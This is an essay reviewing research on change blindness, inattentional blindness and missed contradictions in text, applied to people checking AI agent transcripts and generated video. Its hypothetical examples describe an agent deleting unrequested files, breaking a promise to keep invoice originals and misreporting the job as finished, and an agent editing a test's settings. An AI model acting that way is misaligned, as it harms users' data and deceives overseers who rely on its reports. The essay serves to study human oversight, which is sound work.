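A larger experiment again found a difference between people who are looking for changes and people who are not. In *Change blindness blindness*, Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) showed students photographs of ordinary rooms and tables containing 4 to 11 objects. Between one photograph and the next, the screen went blank for a fifth of a second and one object was replaced by another, such as a clock by a picture. Some students knew to look for the change. Another 102 were searching the first photograph for a pair of glasses, which was never there,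 and learned only afterwards that something had changed. The table shows how often each group could identify the change.

| Objects in the picture | Looking for a change | Looking for glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

The students looking for glasses could view the first picture for as long as they wanted, while the others had two seconds. Those looking for glasses had to check every object to be sure none was a pair of glasses, but they still usually could not say what had changed. The relative benefit of looking for changes was greatest in the pictures with the most objects. With ten objects, students who were looking for a change found it more than five times as often as those who were not, but they still missed half of the changes.

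### People expect to notice

People who have not heard of change blindness usually believe they would see these changes. Levin and colleagues (2000) described four situations from the film and door experiments to a large class of psychology students and asked whether they would have noticed each change. According to Beck and colleagues, an average of 83% predicted they would notice, while only 11% of the people in the original experiments had. Levin and colleagues called this error change blindness blindness. In a second experiment, people made the same mistake when predicting how well somebody else would do, so vanity alone does not explain it.

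The 11% is an average over situations that varied widely in difficulty. Nearly half the pedestrians noticed the swap behind the door, so hardly anyone can have noticed some of the other changes. The size of the overestimate therefore depends on which changes the researchers picked, and they picked ones that surprisingly few people had noticed.

People's explanations suggest that they misunderstand how they notice changes. In later research by Levin and colleagues, which Beck and colleagues summarise, fewer than 15% of participants mentioned memory when explaining their predictions. Some said the changes would "just pop out". Participants were as confident when they imagined more than an hour between the two views as when they imagined one immediately following the other.

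Beck and colleagues found that people especially misjudge how often they notice changes they aren't looking for. They showed other groups of students the same pairs of photographs, told them what would change, and marked the change with arrows. Students who imagined looking for a change predicted that they would have found it 71% of the time, close to the actual 78%. Students who imagined not expecting a change predicted 68%, but people in that position had found only 38%. Knowing the answer does not by itself explain this overconfidence, because the first group also knew the answer and was not overconfident.

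Beck and colleagues also report a larger contrast for the unexpected changes, between 83% predicted and 38% actual. The 83% is the share of students who thought they would notice most of the changes. On average, the students expected to notice 68% of the changes, which is easier to compare with the 38% because the people searching for glasses saw only one change each.

In a second experiment, Beck and colleagues told some students that the viewers had been busy searching for glasses, but this did little to correct the mistake. These students still predicted 66% success. When students made predictions both with and without viewers looking for changes, they expected looking to help by about 11 percentage points. It actually helped by about 37 points, averaged over the three picture sizes in the table. Students also underestimated how much harder crowded pictures are. Each extra object lowered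 actual success by about 11 points when nobody expected a change, but it lowered predictions by only about 5.

People also don't seem to know which changes they are likely to notice. In an earlier experiment that Beck and colleagues describe, people detected probable changes, such as a lamp switching on, more often than improbable ones, such as a blue lamp turning green. Other people predicted that they would detect both equally well.

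This overconfidence matters because people treat not noticing a change as evidence that nothing changed. Beck and colleagues give the example of someone reading a magazine in a doctor's waiting room while a man takes a purse from a chair. This witness may testify that the man took nothing if they are sure they would have noticed the purse disappear, but would say they could not be certain if they knew how easily people miss such things.

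How wrong the confident witness will be can be calculated. Let p be the chance that something changed, before considering what the witness saw, and let h be the chance that the witness would notice a change. If the witness never imagines changes, the chance that something changed although they noticed nothing is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a change is as likely as not (p = 0.5), and a witness notices nothing. If the witness believes they had an 83% chance of noticing a change (h = 0.83), they will put the chance that they missed one at about 15%. If h is really 0.11, the chance is about 47%, barely below the 50% they started with. The two values of h are the predicted and actual detection rates from Levin and colleagues' first experiment. That experiment used unusually difficult changes, and the gap would be smaller for easier ones.

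### A mismatch that does harm without anyone noticing

In all these experiments, missing a change did the viewer no harm. *Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines mismatches that can affect how well people do a task. People who learn from an instructional video usually have different tools, a different room or a different viewpoint from the person on screen. The researchers asked how much such differences matter and whether people can tell.

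Researchers built a small enclosed workspace and filmed instructional videos inside it that matched exactly what participants would see. They made four other versions, each with one mismatch, in the objects' appearance, their starting arrangement, the background or the camera angle. Forty people who had never done the tasks applied a tourniquet and a pressure dressing, made a pinwheel sandwich and baked a mug cake. Each person used one version of the videos throughout. Experts graded recordings of the participants' work step by step.

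Every mismatch lowered the average quality of the work, by between 4.5% and 9.8%. The drop was statistically significant for the starting arrangement and the background, but not for the other two. Participants also took longer with every mismatched version, though these differences could be due to chance. Yet they rated the mismatched videos just as easy to follow and just as helpful as the matching one. The group whose work suffered most was the most likely to agree strongly that the video had improved their work. When the researchers pointed out the mismatch afterwards, some participants said they had not noticed it, and others had noticed it but assumed it did not matter.

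Li and colleagues explain this partly by change blindness, since people following a video attend to the next step rather than the background. The comparison is loose because nothing in the video changed, and participants could have looked from the screen to the table at any time and seen the difference. Those who saw it and dismissed it misjudged its effect, which is not change blindness.

They also had little chance to judge that effect correctly, because nobody used both a matching and a mismatched video. With an average of only eight people per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

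In Li and colleagues' first experiment, sixteen participants could make that comparison because they did each task twice, once with a matching video and once with a popular one from the internet. With the matching video, their work was 11% better and they finished 15.5% faster. This time they noticed the benefit, choosing the matching video in 78% of the comparisons as the one that had helped them do better work. The contrast was also much easier to notice than a single mismatch, because the internet videos differed in many ways at once, including narration and editing.

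## Why do people miss the unexpected while concentrating on a task?

People who are busy with a task can miss even things that take no memory to notice. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock named this inattentional blindness and measured it with a simple method, which *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes. Viewers saw a large cross for a fraction of a second and judged which of its two lines was longer. On the fourth trial, an unexpected object, such as a small black square, appeared along with the cross. Mack and Rock then asked the viewers whether they had seen anything besides the cross.

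That question hinted that something might appear on the next trial. On a final trial, viewers ignored the cross and looked only for the object. They typically saw it on these later trials, so it was not hard to see. Mack and Rock measured inattentional blindness as the difference in detection between the final trial and the fourth.

When the cross appeared where viewers were looking and the object slightly to one side, about 25% missed the object. When the positions were swapped, so that the object appeared where they were looking, about 75% missed it, which poor peripheral vision cannot explain. Viewers had to shift their attention away from the centre of their gaze to judge the cross, and they may have suppressed whatever was at the centre. They still usually noticed their own name or a smiley face, but not their own name with one letter changed.

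### The gorilla experiment

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser and his colleagues found that people could also miss things that stayed in view for several seconds. They overlaid transparent films of two basketball games and asked viewers to press a key whenever one team made a pass. After about half a minute, a woman with an open umbrella walked across the screen for roughly four seconds. Only 6 of 28 viewers reported her, although people who watched without a task always did. But the overlaid films looked ghostly, and many psychologists doubted that the result applied much to ordinary scenes.

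Simons and Chabris filmed new 75-second videos in which three players in white and three in black moved around in front of lifts, each team passing its own ball. After about 45 seconds, either a tall woman with an umbrella or a shorter woman in a full gorilla suit walked through the game, taking five seconds to cross. They made each video in two versions. One overlaid separate films, as Neisser had done, and the other was an ordinary recording in which people could block one another from view.

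Each viewer watched one video and silently counted the passes made by one team. Some kept a single total, while others had the harder task of counting bounced and aerial passes separately. Afterwards they answered up to four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla, or a woman carrying an umbrella, walk across the screen. Simons and Chabris excluded 36 of the 228 participants, mostly for already knowing about such experiments or not keeping a proper count. That left 192, with 12 for each combination of video, task and team.

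Overall, 46% of viewers missed the woman or the gorilla. Misses were more common in the overlaid films, at 58%, but 33% of viewers still missed the event in the ordinary recordings. The harder task raised the miss rate from 36% to 55%. Most of that increase came from the overlaid films, where misses rose from 44% to 73%. In the ordinary recordings they rose from 29% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

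The average combines conditions with very different results. Among viewers doing the easy task with the white team in an ordinary recording, 7 of 12 missed the gorilla but nobody missed the umbrella woman. Making the gorilla more conspicuous did not obviously help. In an extra video, it stayed in view for nine seconds, stopping among the players to face the camera and thump its chest. Of 12 new viewers, 6 missed it. With such small groups, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

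Simons and Chabris found only a weak relationship between noticing the unexpected event and miscounting the passes, so the people who noticed it had not simply stopped counting.

None of the 88 viewers who had missed the gorilla or the umbrella woman said they remembered the event when asked directly, and several did not believe it had happened until they saw the video again. By contrast, more than half of the pedestrians who were asked about a missing basketball remembered it. Simons and Chabris suggest that a conversation only drew the pedestrians' attention away from the ball, whereas viewers counting passes had to actively ignore other people moving through the same space. Ignoring the other team may have kept them from forming any memory of the gorilla that they could recall when asked.

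### What people ignore

Viewers counting the white team's passes missed the black gorilla suit far more often than those counting the black team's. Researchers attribute such results to attentional set, the features a person is prepared to look for or ignore during a task.

Nartker and colleagues tested this with simpler displays. People counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the sides of a box, while an extra black or white shape crossed the box for five seconds. In another experiment, everyone counted white squares and the extra shape was orange or green. The table compares these results with the basketball videos. The first two figures for the videos are for the gorilla, and the third is for the woman with the umbrella, whose pale clothes matched neither team.

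| Colour of the unexpected thing | Missed in the basketball videos | Missed among the bouncing squares |
|---|---|---|
| Same as what the viewer was counting | 42% | 29% |
| Same as what the viewer was ignoring | 73% | 87% |
| Different from both | 35% | 29% |

Simons and Chabris concluded that people are more likely to notice things that resemble what they are attending to. They acknowledged that people may instead be less likely to notice things that resemble what they are ignoring, and the results in the table fit that explanation better. People noticed objects that matched what they were counting no more often than objects that matched neither group, but they missed objects that matched what they were ignoring two to three times as often. The comparison is rough, because the umbrella stuck up above the players' heads and the orange and green shapes were especially vivid.

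Rosenholtz describes the idea that viewers counting the black team's passes apply a mental filter for black, which accidentally lets the gorilla through. She objects that a visual system would be badly designed if people noticed things outside their task only through such accidents. Her objection is weaker if the main effect is that people suppress whatever resembles what they are ignoring.

People can miss something even when it stands out. Nothing else in the box was orange or green, and the shape was visible for five seconds, but 29% of people said they had not noticed it.

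### Does expertise protect people?

Counting passes is an unfamiliar task for most people, so experts doing their usual work might have more attention to spare. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* with 24 radiologists, who each searched five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. A CT scan is a stack of images showing successive slices of the body, and the radiologists had about three minutes to scroll through each stack. Each scan contained about ten nodules. The last scan had 239 slices, and a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, faded in and out over five of them.

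Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and that eye tracking showed 12 of them had looked straight at it. Their attentional set may have worked against them, because the gorilla was dark and the nodules they were looking for were bright.

Drew and colleagues gave the same task to 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla. Even if radiologists were no better than other people at noticing it, a result this favourable to them would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that expertise helped, though it is strong evidence that any benefit was small.

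A gorilla may be an unfair test, because radiologists have no reason to look for one. They do have to report incidental findings, which are medically important abnormalities other than the one they are searching for. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists learn to look for such findings and may have search strategies for catching them. However, the 2024 review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five radiology studies and includes cases in which people missed relevant findings, such as a large breast mass.

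*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons between experts and novices, involving 1,153 people. Overall, 56% of the experts and 62% of the novices missed the unexpected thing. In the weighted estimate, experts had 1.33 times the novices' odds of noticing it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 2.28. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit from expertise, no benefit or a small disadvantage. Individual comparisons differed widely, as these six show.

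| Experts | Task | Unexpected thing | Experts who missed it | Novices who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | Simulated traffic stop | Pistol on the dashboard | 33% | 58% |
| Basketball players | Counting passes | Gorilla | 38% | 67% |
| Advanced life support providers | Assessing a filmed resuscitation | Disconnected oxygen supply | 70% | 80% |
| Soldiers who monitor security cameras | Watching a staged crime | Woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 60% | 50% |
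| Anaesthetists | Looking for abnormalities in filmed surgery | Head movements and a leaking catheter | 68% | 39% |
| Experienced nurses | Treating a simulated patient | Signs needed for the diagnosis | 52% | 16% |

Many of these groups were small, with a median of 73 people per comparison, counting experts and novices together. Ekelund and colleagues calculate that a single study would need more than 1,000 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they estimate.

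Expertise may free attention only when a task has become nearly automatic. The radiologists found just 55% of the nodules on average, so the search was probably still demanding for them. Practice can help with simpler tasks. In one of Neisser's experiments, 48% of viewers who had first practised on two similar videos noticed the umbrella woman, compared with 21% (6 of 28) of those who had not practised.

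Ekelund and colleagues found no sign that experts are better at noticing an unexpected thing when it matters in their field, as a gun does to a police officer. But their data suggest that experts and novices alike are more likely to notice something relevant to their current task. In one set of experiments, paramedics with special driver training and ordinary drivers judged whether photographs of roads showed a safe situation. Across both groups, about 90% missed a rubbish bin, 53% a standing pedestrian, 33% a pushchair and 9% a running child. This order matches how much each one matters to a judgement about safety, though some may simply have been easier to see.

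Expertise may even make some misses more likely. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that, when it was large, professional analysts missed it more often than novices did. They attribute this to skill, because analysts learn to ignore marks that do not help them match prints. This filtering is useful, but it can make analysts miss a mark that matters.

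### Did they see nothing at all?

A person who says they saw nothing might have seen the gorilla and forgotten it. If so, more people should report it when asked sooner. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment by Becklen and Cervone (1983) that tested this with the umbrella video. About 35% of viewers reported the woman when the whole video played, and 33% did when it stopped just after she left. When the video stopped with her still in the middle of the screen, only 7% reported her.

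Ward and Scholl told people to respond immediately if anything unexpected happened. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing*, 13 of 100 people who had missed one unexpected event then missed a new one despite this instruction. They responded promptly when the event they already knew about happened again. These results suggest that most misses are unlikely to be due to forgetting, though they can't rule out that people see the event and forget it almost instantly.

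Another possibility is that people saw something but were too unsure to say so. Nartker and colleagues tested this by asking people to guess what had appeared after they reported noticing nothing. In their first experiment, based on Mack and Rock's method, a red line appeared to the left or right of the display, and 107 of 374 people said they had noticed nothing unusual. Of those 107, 68 (64%) correctly guessed the side, compared with about half expected by chance. In a similar experiment with a red or blue line, 59% of those who had noticed nothing correctly guessed the colour.

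People who missed the orange or green shape knew much less about it. Their guesses about its colour and shape were slightly better than chance (equivalent to about 52% and 55% correct), and their guesses about its location were no better than chance. The researchers could detect the small effect for colour and shape only because more than 2,300 people had missed the shape.

Nartker and colleagues' main claim, as the paper's title indicates, is about sensitivity. They also suggest, more tentatively, that many of these people were partly aware of the object and reported it too cautiously. As a rough estimate from their figures, people with the same sensitivity but no bias towards answering no would have missed the orange or green shape about 16% of the time instead of 29%, while false reports would have risen from 7% to about 16%.

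That estimate is hard to reconcile with how little people knew about the shape's colour. If nearly half of the misses came from caution, one might expect those people to guess the colour correctly more than 52% of the time. Perhaps they sensed something extra without taking in what it looked like.

Two reviewers for *eLife*, which published the study, thought its findings left most inattentional blindness intact. One reasoned that if the 39 people who answered wrong in the first experiment were guessing blindly, about 39 of the 68 correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which leaves 29 people who knew something. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line lowers the miss rate from 29% to 21%. For the orange and green shapes, the same method lowers the miss rate by no more than about three percentage points.

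Nartker and colleagues replied that this calculation wrongly sorts people into those who saw the line and those who did not. They argued that seeing comes in degrees, and that someone can have weak evidence of an object and still guess wrongly. Their objection is reasonable, but the reviewer's figures are still a useful rough guide. Most people who denied seeing the object could tell the researchers little about it.

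The reviewers also disputed a result about confidence. In one experiment, 204 people said they were highly confident they had noticed nothing, yet as a group they guessed the side of the line better than chance. One reviewer pointed out that 18 of them were also highly confident in their guess, which suggested they had misread the questions. Nartker and colleagues answered that a person can doubt that anything appeared and still be sure which side it would have been on. Leaving out the 18 would lower the group's accuracy only from roughly 60% to 58%, so misreading probably does not explain the whole effect.

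The other reviewer noted that many earlier studies, including the gorilla experiment, asked several questions instead of one. Nartker and colleagues replied that these were mostly yes-or-no questions too, and that someone who has already said no may be reluctant to take it back. The reviewer also suggested that an object can influence people's guesses without their being aware of it. Nartker and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out with their data.

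### Errors that are not on the list

A person checking an agent's transcript for specific things, such as whether the agent changed the right file and whether the tests passed, is in much the same position as a viewer counting basketball passes. Suppose the agent also deleted a folder nobody had asked it to touch. The reviewer may look straight at that line and not register it, as 12 of the radiologists did with the gorilla. They are probably most likely to miss it if it looks like the routine entries they are skipping. Evidence that the reviewer opened the step and spent time on it therefore does not show that they noticed the deletion.

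Nearly all the experiments used pictures or films, so it is less certain how often people miss the unexpected in text. This does happen to careful readers. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a repeated word in an email that the writer has carefully proofread.

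## What does this predict about checking a long video or transcript?

Generated video is much like film. It has cuts, or a camera that pans away and back, and its people and objects should stay the same throughout. An agent transcript has no shots, but each part of a film has a rough counterpart in it. One counterpart of a cut is a tool call, in which the agent hands a job to another program, such as a web browser, and gets back a result.

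| In a film | In an agent transcript |
|---|---|
| Cut | Scroll, page break, tool call, or summary of earlier steps |
| Plot | Progress towards the goal |
| Prop or costume | File name, quantity, permission or earlier promise |
| Continuity error | Any of these that differs later when it should have stayed the same |

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 40 invoices to an archive. At step 6 the agent finds the 40 invoices and promises to keep the originals until someone has checked the copies. At step 31 it deletes the originals to free up space. At step 34 it lists 38 files in the archive and reports that it has finished. Each step looks normal by itself, and together they look like the routine work of finding files, copying them and tidying up. Only a reader who remembers the number and the promise, or goes back to look for them, will see that two invoices are missing and that nobody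 checked the copies.

The comparison is loosest for cuts, which in a film hide the transient, the brief visual signal that draws attention to a change. A transcript has no transient to hide when step 34 disagrees with step 6, so its reader has to rely on memory and comparison throughout, as film viewers do at a cut. Someone watching the agent's browser live is better off because they may see an item vanish from a list. A summary is a more drastic break than a scroll, because someone who reads only the summary never sees the earlier view.

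### Can't a reader just look again?

A transcript, unlike a film, stays on the page, so one might expect its readers to escape change blindness.

Readers keep the gist of a text but lose its surface details, as viewers do with a scene. They rarely notice when letters switch case during an eye movement, and Simons notes that people confuse sentences that say the same thing in different words. Experiments with planted contradictions test whether readers also miss conflicts in meaning.

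In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked 94 students to search short factual texts for contradictions. The students saw a worked example first, then read at their own pace with the whole text in front of them. In two of each student's three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. Half the students read single paragraphs. The others read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones that weren't involved in the contradiction.

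The wording of the last sentence also varied. One text, for example, described how often voters change their preferences. In one version, the last sentence offered an explanation for "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it. In the other, it suggested that confusion kept voters out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information. The table shows the share of contradictions that students missed.

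| Contradictory detail presented as | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | 11% | 36% |
| New | 32% | 62% |

Overall, misses rose from 21% to 49% when students read three paragraphs instead of one, although the contradiction was still between neighbouring sentences. In texts without contradictions, 15% of those reading one paragraph and 19% of those reading three wrongly flagged one of the last two sentences, so the rise in misses was not simply due to students becoming more reluctant to report contradictions. These figures imply that sensitivity fell from roughly 1.8 to 0.9. The estimate is rough because students had to explain a real contradiction to get credit for it, while false reports counted even without a good explanation.

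Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers compare a sentence with earlier text mainly when its wording refers back to that text. If the sentence sounds new, they simply add it to what they have already understood. A longer text also gives readers more earlier passages to connect a new sentence to, and some of those connections don't reveal that the sentence contradicts something earlier.

These students could reread, but the experiment did not record whether they did. Baker and Anderson (1981) recorded rereading in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*. Their 90 students read history texts on a computer that showed one sentence at a time and let them go back within a paragraph. In some texts, one word was altered to create a conflict. For example, all industries were in private hands in one sentence, but the textile industry was in government hands in the next. Students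 spent longer on such sentences, but only 16% went straight back to the previous one. When the altered word contradicted the paragraph's main point, 31% did. Later, all the students saw the paragraphs again and had to identify the inconsistent sentence, if there was one. About a third of their answers were wrong. Being able to reread therefore helps less than one might expect, though some students who did not look back may have checked the earlier sentence from memory.

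Some readers notice a conflict and resolve it themselves. Baker and Anderson describe an earlier study by Baker in which students identified only 38% of the confusing passages, even after learning that there were some and getting a chance to reread. Some had inferred something that resolved the problem, and others had thought it too trivial to pursue. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (Otero and Kintsch, 1992) found that people who missed a contradiction often recalled only one side of it afterwards, recalled neither, or explained it away. Otero and Kintsch think these readers trusted their overall interpretation or prior beliefs too much. A reviewer who has decided that the agent is competent might likewise assume that the two missing invoices were duplicates.

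Readers may also fail to use information they already have. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, first confirmed that people slow down at inconsistent sentences. In a second experiment, people asked to judge whether the sentences were consistent missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In a third, the researchers turned the sentences into direct questions, which people answered about as accurately whether the original sentence had been consistent or inconsistent. This resembles the pedestrians who remembered a missing basketball only when someone asked about it.

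### The Moses illusion

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this failure to notice a false detail the Moses illusion. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) gives the example of readers who see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean. Rereading the sentence reveals no contradiction within it, because the correct fact is in the reader's memory.

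Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates two decades of experiments on the illusion. In the first, by Erickson and Mattson (1981), people fell for 52% of the false questions. Others who judged the same content as true or false statements fell for 26.5%. Pace may explain part of the difference, since each question appeared for five seconds, while the statements were in a booklet.

False details that suit the topic get past more readers. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), people missed 29% of the substitutes closely related to the right word and 16% of those loosely related to it. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. Depending on the wording, 26% to 46% noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, and 73% to 93% noticed it when the crash involved a bicycle. Burials are a normal part of the story of a plane crash.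 When the question was about the "surviving dead", only 23% objected.

People seem to miss the error because they answer with the first thing that comes to mind. Forgetting the right answer is not the main cause. Reder and Kusbit (1991) had some people study the relevant facts just beforehand, which lowered the rate of illusions only from 35% to 31%. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that a hard-to-read font made people better at catching false questions but worse at answering sound ones, as if they trusted their first answer less.

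These experiments used single sentences or short passages, so they provide little evidence about the effect of length. They more closely resemble an agent's request for approval. If a user selected ten customers and the agent asks whether to email "the 12 customers you selected", the user will probably think about the email and not the number.

### Prediction 1: reviewers mostly miss errors that fit the gist

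In the flicker experiments, people took longer to find changes to marginal parts of a scene, and the Moses illusion is strongest when the false detail suits the topic. Reviewers should therefore be more likely to miss that an archive has only 38 invoices than that an agent started booking flights halfway through the job. Errors that fit the gist can still be serious, and losing invoices would be one example.

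One reading experiment counts against this prediction. Baker and Anderson's students identified contradictions about details as often as contradictions about the main point. But they expected a test on everything they read, and 41% of those who found the contradictory detail classed it as a main idea, so the details may not have seemed marginal to them.

To test this prediction, researchers need to plant known errors in the material and have people who have not seen the reviewers' results rate how much each error changes the story. If reviewers miss errors that change the story as often as errors that leave it intact, the prediction is wrong. Without independent ratings, the prediction could not be disproved, because anyone could say afterwards that a missed error must have fitted the gist.

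### Prediction 2: reviewers miss more errors that show only in a distant comparison

To notice that the kangaroo's pouch has gone, a viewer must have encoded it, kept it in memory and compared it with the later view. Greater distance between the two views gives each of these processes more chance to fail. A longer transcript also has more possible comparisons. A transcript of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 steps and 4,950 for 100. A reviewer doesn't need to check every pair, but doesn't know in advance which pair is inconsistent.

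The reading experiments support this prediction less directly than they may seem to, because Glenberg and colleagues lengthened the text but kept the contradictory sentences together. In one of their unpublished pilot studies, a passage late in a 1,600-word text contradicted something implied earlier, and every reader missed it. But those readers were not told to look for contradictions, and they had to infer one side of this one. People can also miss a contradiction between two adjacent words, as they did with "surviving dead".

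Researchers could test this prediction directly by planting the same wrong number in two copies of a transcript, with the correct number one step earlier in one copy and forty steps earlier in the other. If reviewers missed the error equally often in both copies, the prediction would be wrong.

### Prediction 3: following the story lowers detection compared with searching for a named discrepancy

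Film viewers missed far fewer changes of actor when they were watching for them, but the effect is smaller for readers. In one experiment (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996), people who only had to spot false questions were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also had to answer the questions. Büttner notes that a shift in bias seems to explain at least part of this difference. Readers may also neglect particular kinds of detail in stories. In *Do Readers Construct Spatial Representations in Naturalistic Story Comprehension* (Zwaan and van Oostendorp, 1993), students who read a complex story in the normal way passed quickly over spatial information and were relatively poor at verifying it.

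A general warning to look for errors may not be enough. Baker and Anderson warned half their students that some paragraphs contained conflicting information. The warning did not affect how long they read, how much they looked back or how well they detected the conflicts, perhaps because all the students were already reading carefully for a test. A specific instruction, such as to check that the number of invoices stays at 40, helps more because the reviewer knows what to remember.

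The prediction fails if reviewers with that instruction miss as many wrong counts as reviewers who are judging whether the agent finished the job. It also fails if they catch more wrong counts but their false alarms rise to match. In a follow-up by Baker and Anderson, students had to explain the inconsistencies they found, and only 29% of responses to consistent paragraphs correctly said there were none. Many students objected to statements that conflicted with what they already believed about history.

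### Prediction 4: reviewers miss errors outside their assigned checks even when they look at them

Readers, like the radiologists who missed the gorilla, can look straight at an error without noticing it. Reder and Kusbit showed people questions one word at a time and recorded how long they spent on each word. According to Büttner's summary, people who missed a false detail had spent longer on the wrong word than on the other content words, so they had not skipped it.

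Testing this requires a record of what each reviewer looked at, from eye tracking or the time spent on each step. If reviewers who read the line about access report it as often as they report a failed test, focusing on assigned checks is not causing the misses. If nearly all the misses come from steps that reviewers never opened, getting them to read more would prevent most of the misses.

### Prediction 5: confidence barely separates caught errors from missed ones

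Glenberg and colleagues asked students to rate how well they had understood each text from 1 to 4. Students gave a 3 or 4 in 80% of cases where they had caught the contradiction and in 68% of cases where they had missed it. A high rating was therefore only weak evidence that a student had caught the contradiction. Students had missed it in 32% of the texts they rated 3 or 4, compared with 46% of those they rated lower.

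The rating is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a person can understand a text well and see that it contradicts itself. But *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader* (Baker, 1989) reviewed a wider range of research and also concluded that adults are remarkably poor at judging how well they have understood a text. Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they understand until something signals a problem. A reader who misses a contradiction gets no such signal and stays confident. People's overconfidence about noticing visual changes may have a similar cause.

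Change blindness predicts that reviewers' confidence will be a poor guide to which reviews need a second check. This prediction would be wrong if rechecking the least confident fifth of the reviews recovered most of the missed errors.

### Prediction 6: reviewers miss slow drift more than an abrupt change

People who watched cartoons for changes missed more of the slow changes than the fast ones, because slow changes produce only a weak transient. In a generated video, more reviewers should miss a jacket that turns from blue to purple over 20 seconds than one that changes colour instantly in the middle of a shot.

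The prediction is weaker for transcripts. An agent can drift from its task, as when it sets out to fix one failing test, then edits the test's settings, then rewrites the program the test was checking. Each step follows from the one before, so none looks like a departure. But an abrupt change in a transcript produces no transient either, and in the experiments with photographs, people found gradual changes to objects about as often as changes hidden by a blank screen. Drift also shows up in more steps, which gives the reviewer more chances to notice it.

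Researchers could test this by making the same total change to a task either in one step or spread over ten. If reviewers catch the gradual change at least as often as the one-step change, the prediction fails for text, even if it holds for video.

### The arithmetic of length

Even a reviewer who rarely misses an error will probably miss one in a long enough transcript. If the reviewer catches each error with probability h, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n errors slips through is

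1 − hⁿ

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of missing at least one error out of ten. To bring that chance down to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 99.5% of errors. If 2% of an agent's steps contain an error and the reviewer catches 90% of those errors, at least one error survives in 18% of 100-step transcripts and in 63% of 500-step ones.

There is some evidence that misses are independent. Glenberg and colleagues gave each student two texts that contained a contradiction, and counted how many students missed the contradiction and still gave a high rating in neither text, one or both. Among those who read three paragraphs, independence predicted about 18.5, 22 and 6.5 students, and the actual numbers were 18, 23 and 6. But two texts are a short session, and in a longer one a tired reviewer might miss several errors in a row.

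Such clustering makes a reviewer more likely to catch every error. A reviewer who catches all errors on half of all days and 80% of them on the other half averages 90%, but misses at least one of ten errors only 45% of the time. Differences in how easy errors are to detect have the opposite effect. If nine errors each have a 98% chance of being caught and the tenth, which fits the gist, has an 18% chance, the average is still 90%, but the reviewer misses at least one error 85% of the time.

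These calculations assume that the detection rate stays the same as the material gets longer, which is probably too optimistic. Students caught 79% of contradictions in one paragraph and 51% in three. With ten independent errors, a reviewer would have a 91% chance of missing at least one at the first rate, and would almost certainly miss at least one at the second.

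## How many errors do people miss in AI-generated video?

Chinchure and colleagues had new annotators review 80 of their 600 generated clips. The new annotators reported only about a quarter to a third of the errors that earlier annotators had marked. They did worst on errors in which things appear or disappear, which are the most like continuity errors in film. But an annotator can see an error without reporting it, so the true miss rate is less certain than these figures suggest.

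### Checking 80 clips again

Chinchure and colleagues made the clips by giving 200 text prompts to three video generators, Veo 3, Seedance and LTX-2. Annotators went through every clip in two rounds. The researchers pooled the reports, merged any two that described the same error at nearly the same time, and used the resulting 1,604 errors as the answer key. The new annotators had not taken part in the second round, but some may have worked on the first and so had already seen the clips.

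A new annotator's report matched an error in the key only if both its explanation and its timing agreed with the key's. A language model rated how similar the two explanations were on a ten-point scale, and a match required at least 7. On 100 test pairs, the model's ratings correlated fairly well with people's (0.77). The timing agreed if at least 70% of the segment the new annotator marked fell inside the key's segment. Each report could match only one error.

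Suppose the key lists a kangaroo's pouch disappearing between 3 and 5 seconds into a clip. An annotator who describes this error gets a match by marking 3.5 to 5 seconds, but not by marking 2 to 6 seconds, because only half of that longer segment falls inside the key's.

Under this strict rule, the new annotators matched 26.8% of the errors. When only the explanation had to agree, they matched 34.4%. The table shows the strict-rule results for each type of error.

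| Type of error | Example | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | The clip leaves out something the prompt asked for | 45.0% |
| Physics | An object floats | 33.9% |
| Motion | Two objects pass through each other | 30.0% |
| Logic | A person holds two poses at once | 21.4% |
| Anatomy | A body changes shape | 17.6% |
| Appearance or disappearance | A person or object vanishes between frames | 12.1% |

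These percentages come from small numbers. If the 80 clips resembled the rest, they contained about 36 appearance and disappearance errors, and the new annotators matched about four of them. The true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%. The rate for prompt errors is still higher, at about 33% to 57% by a similar estimate.

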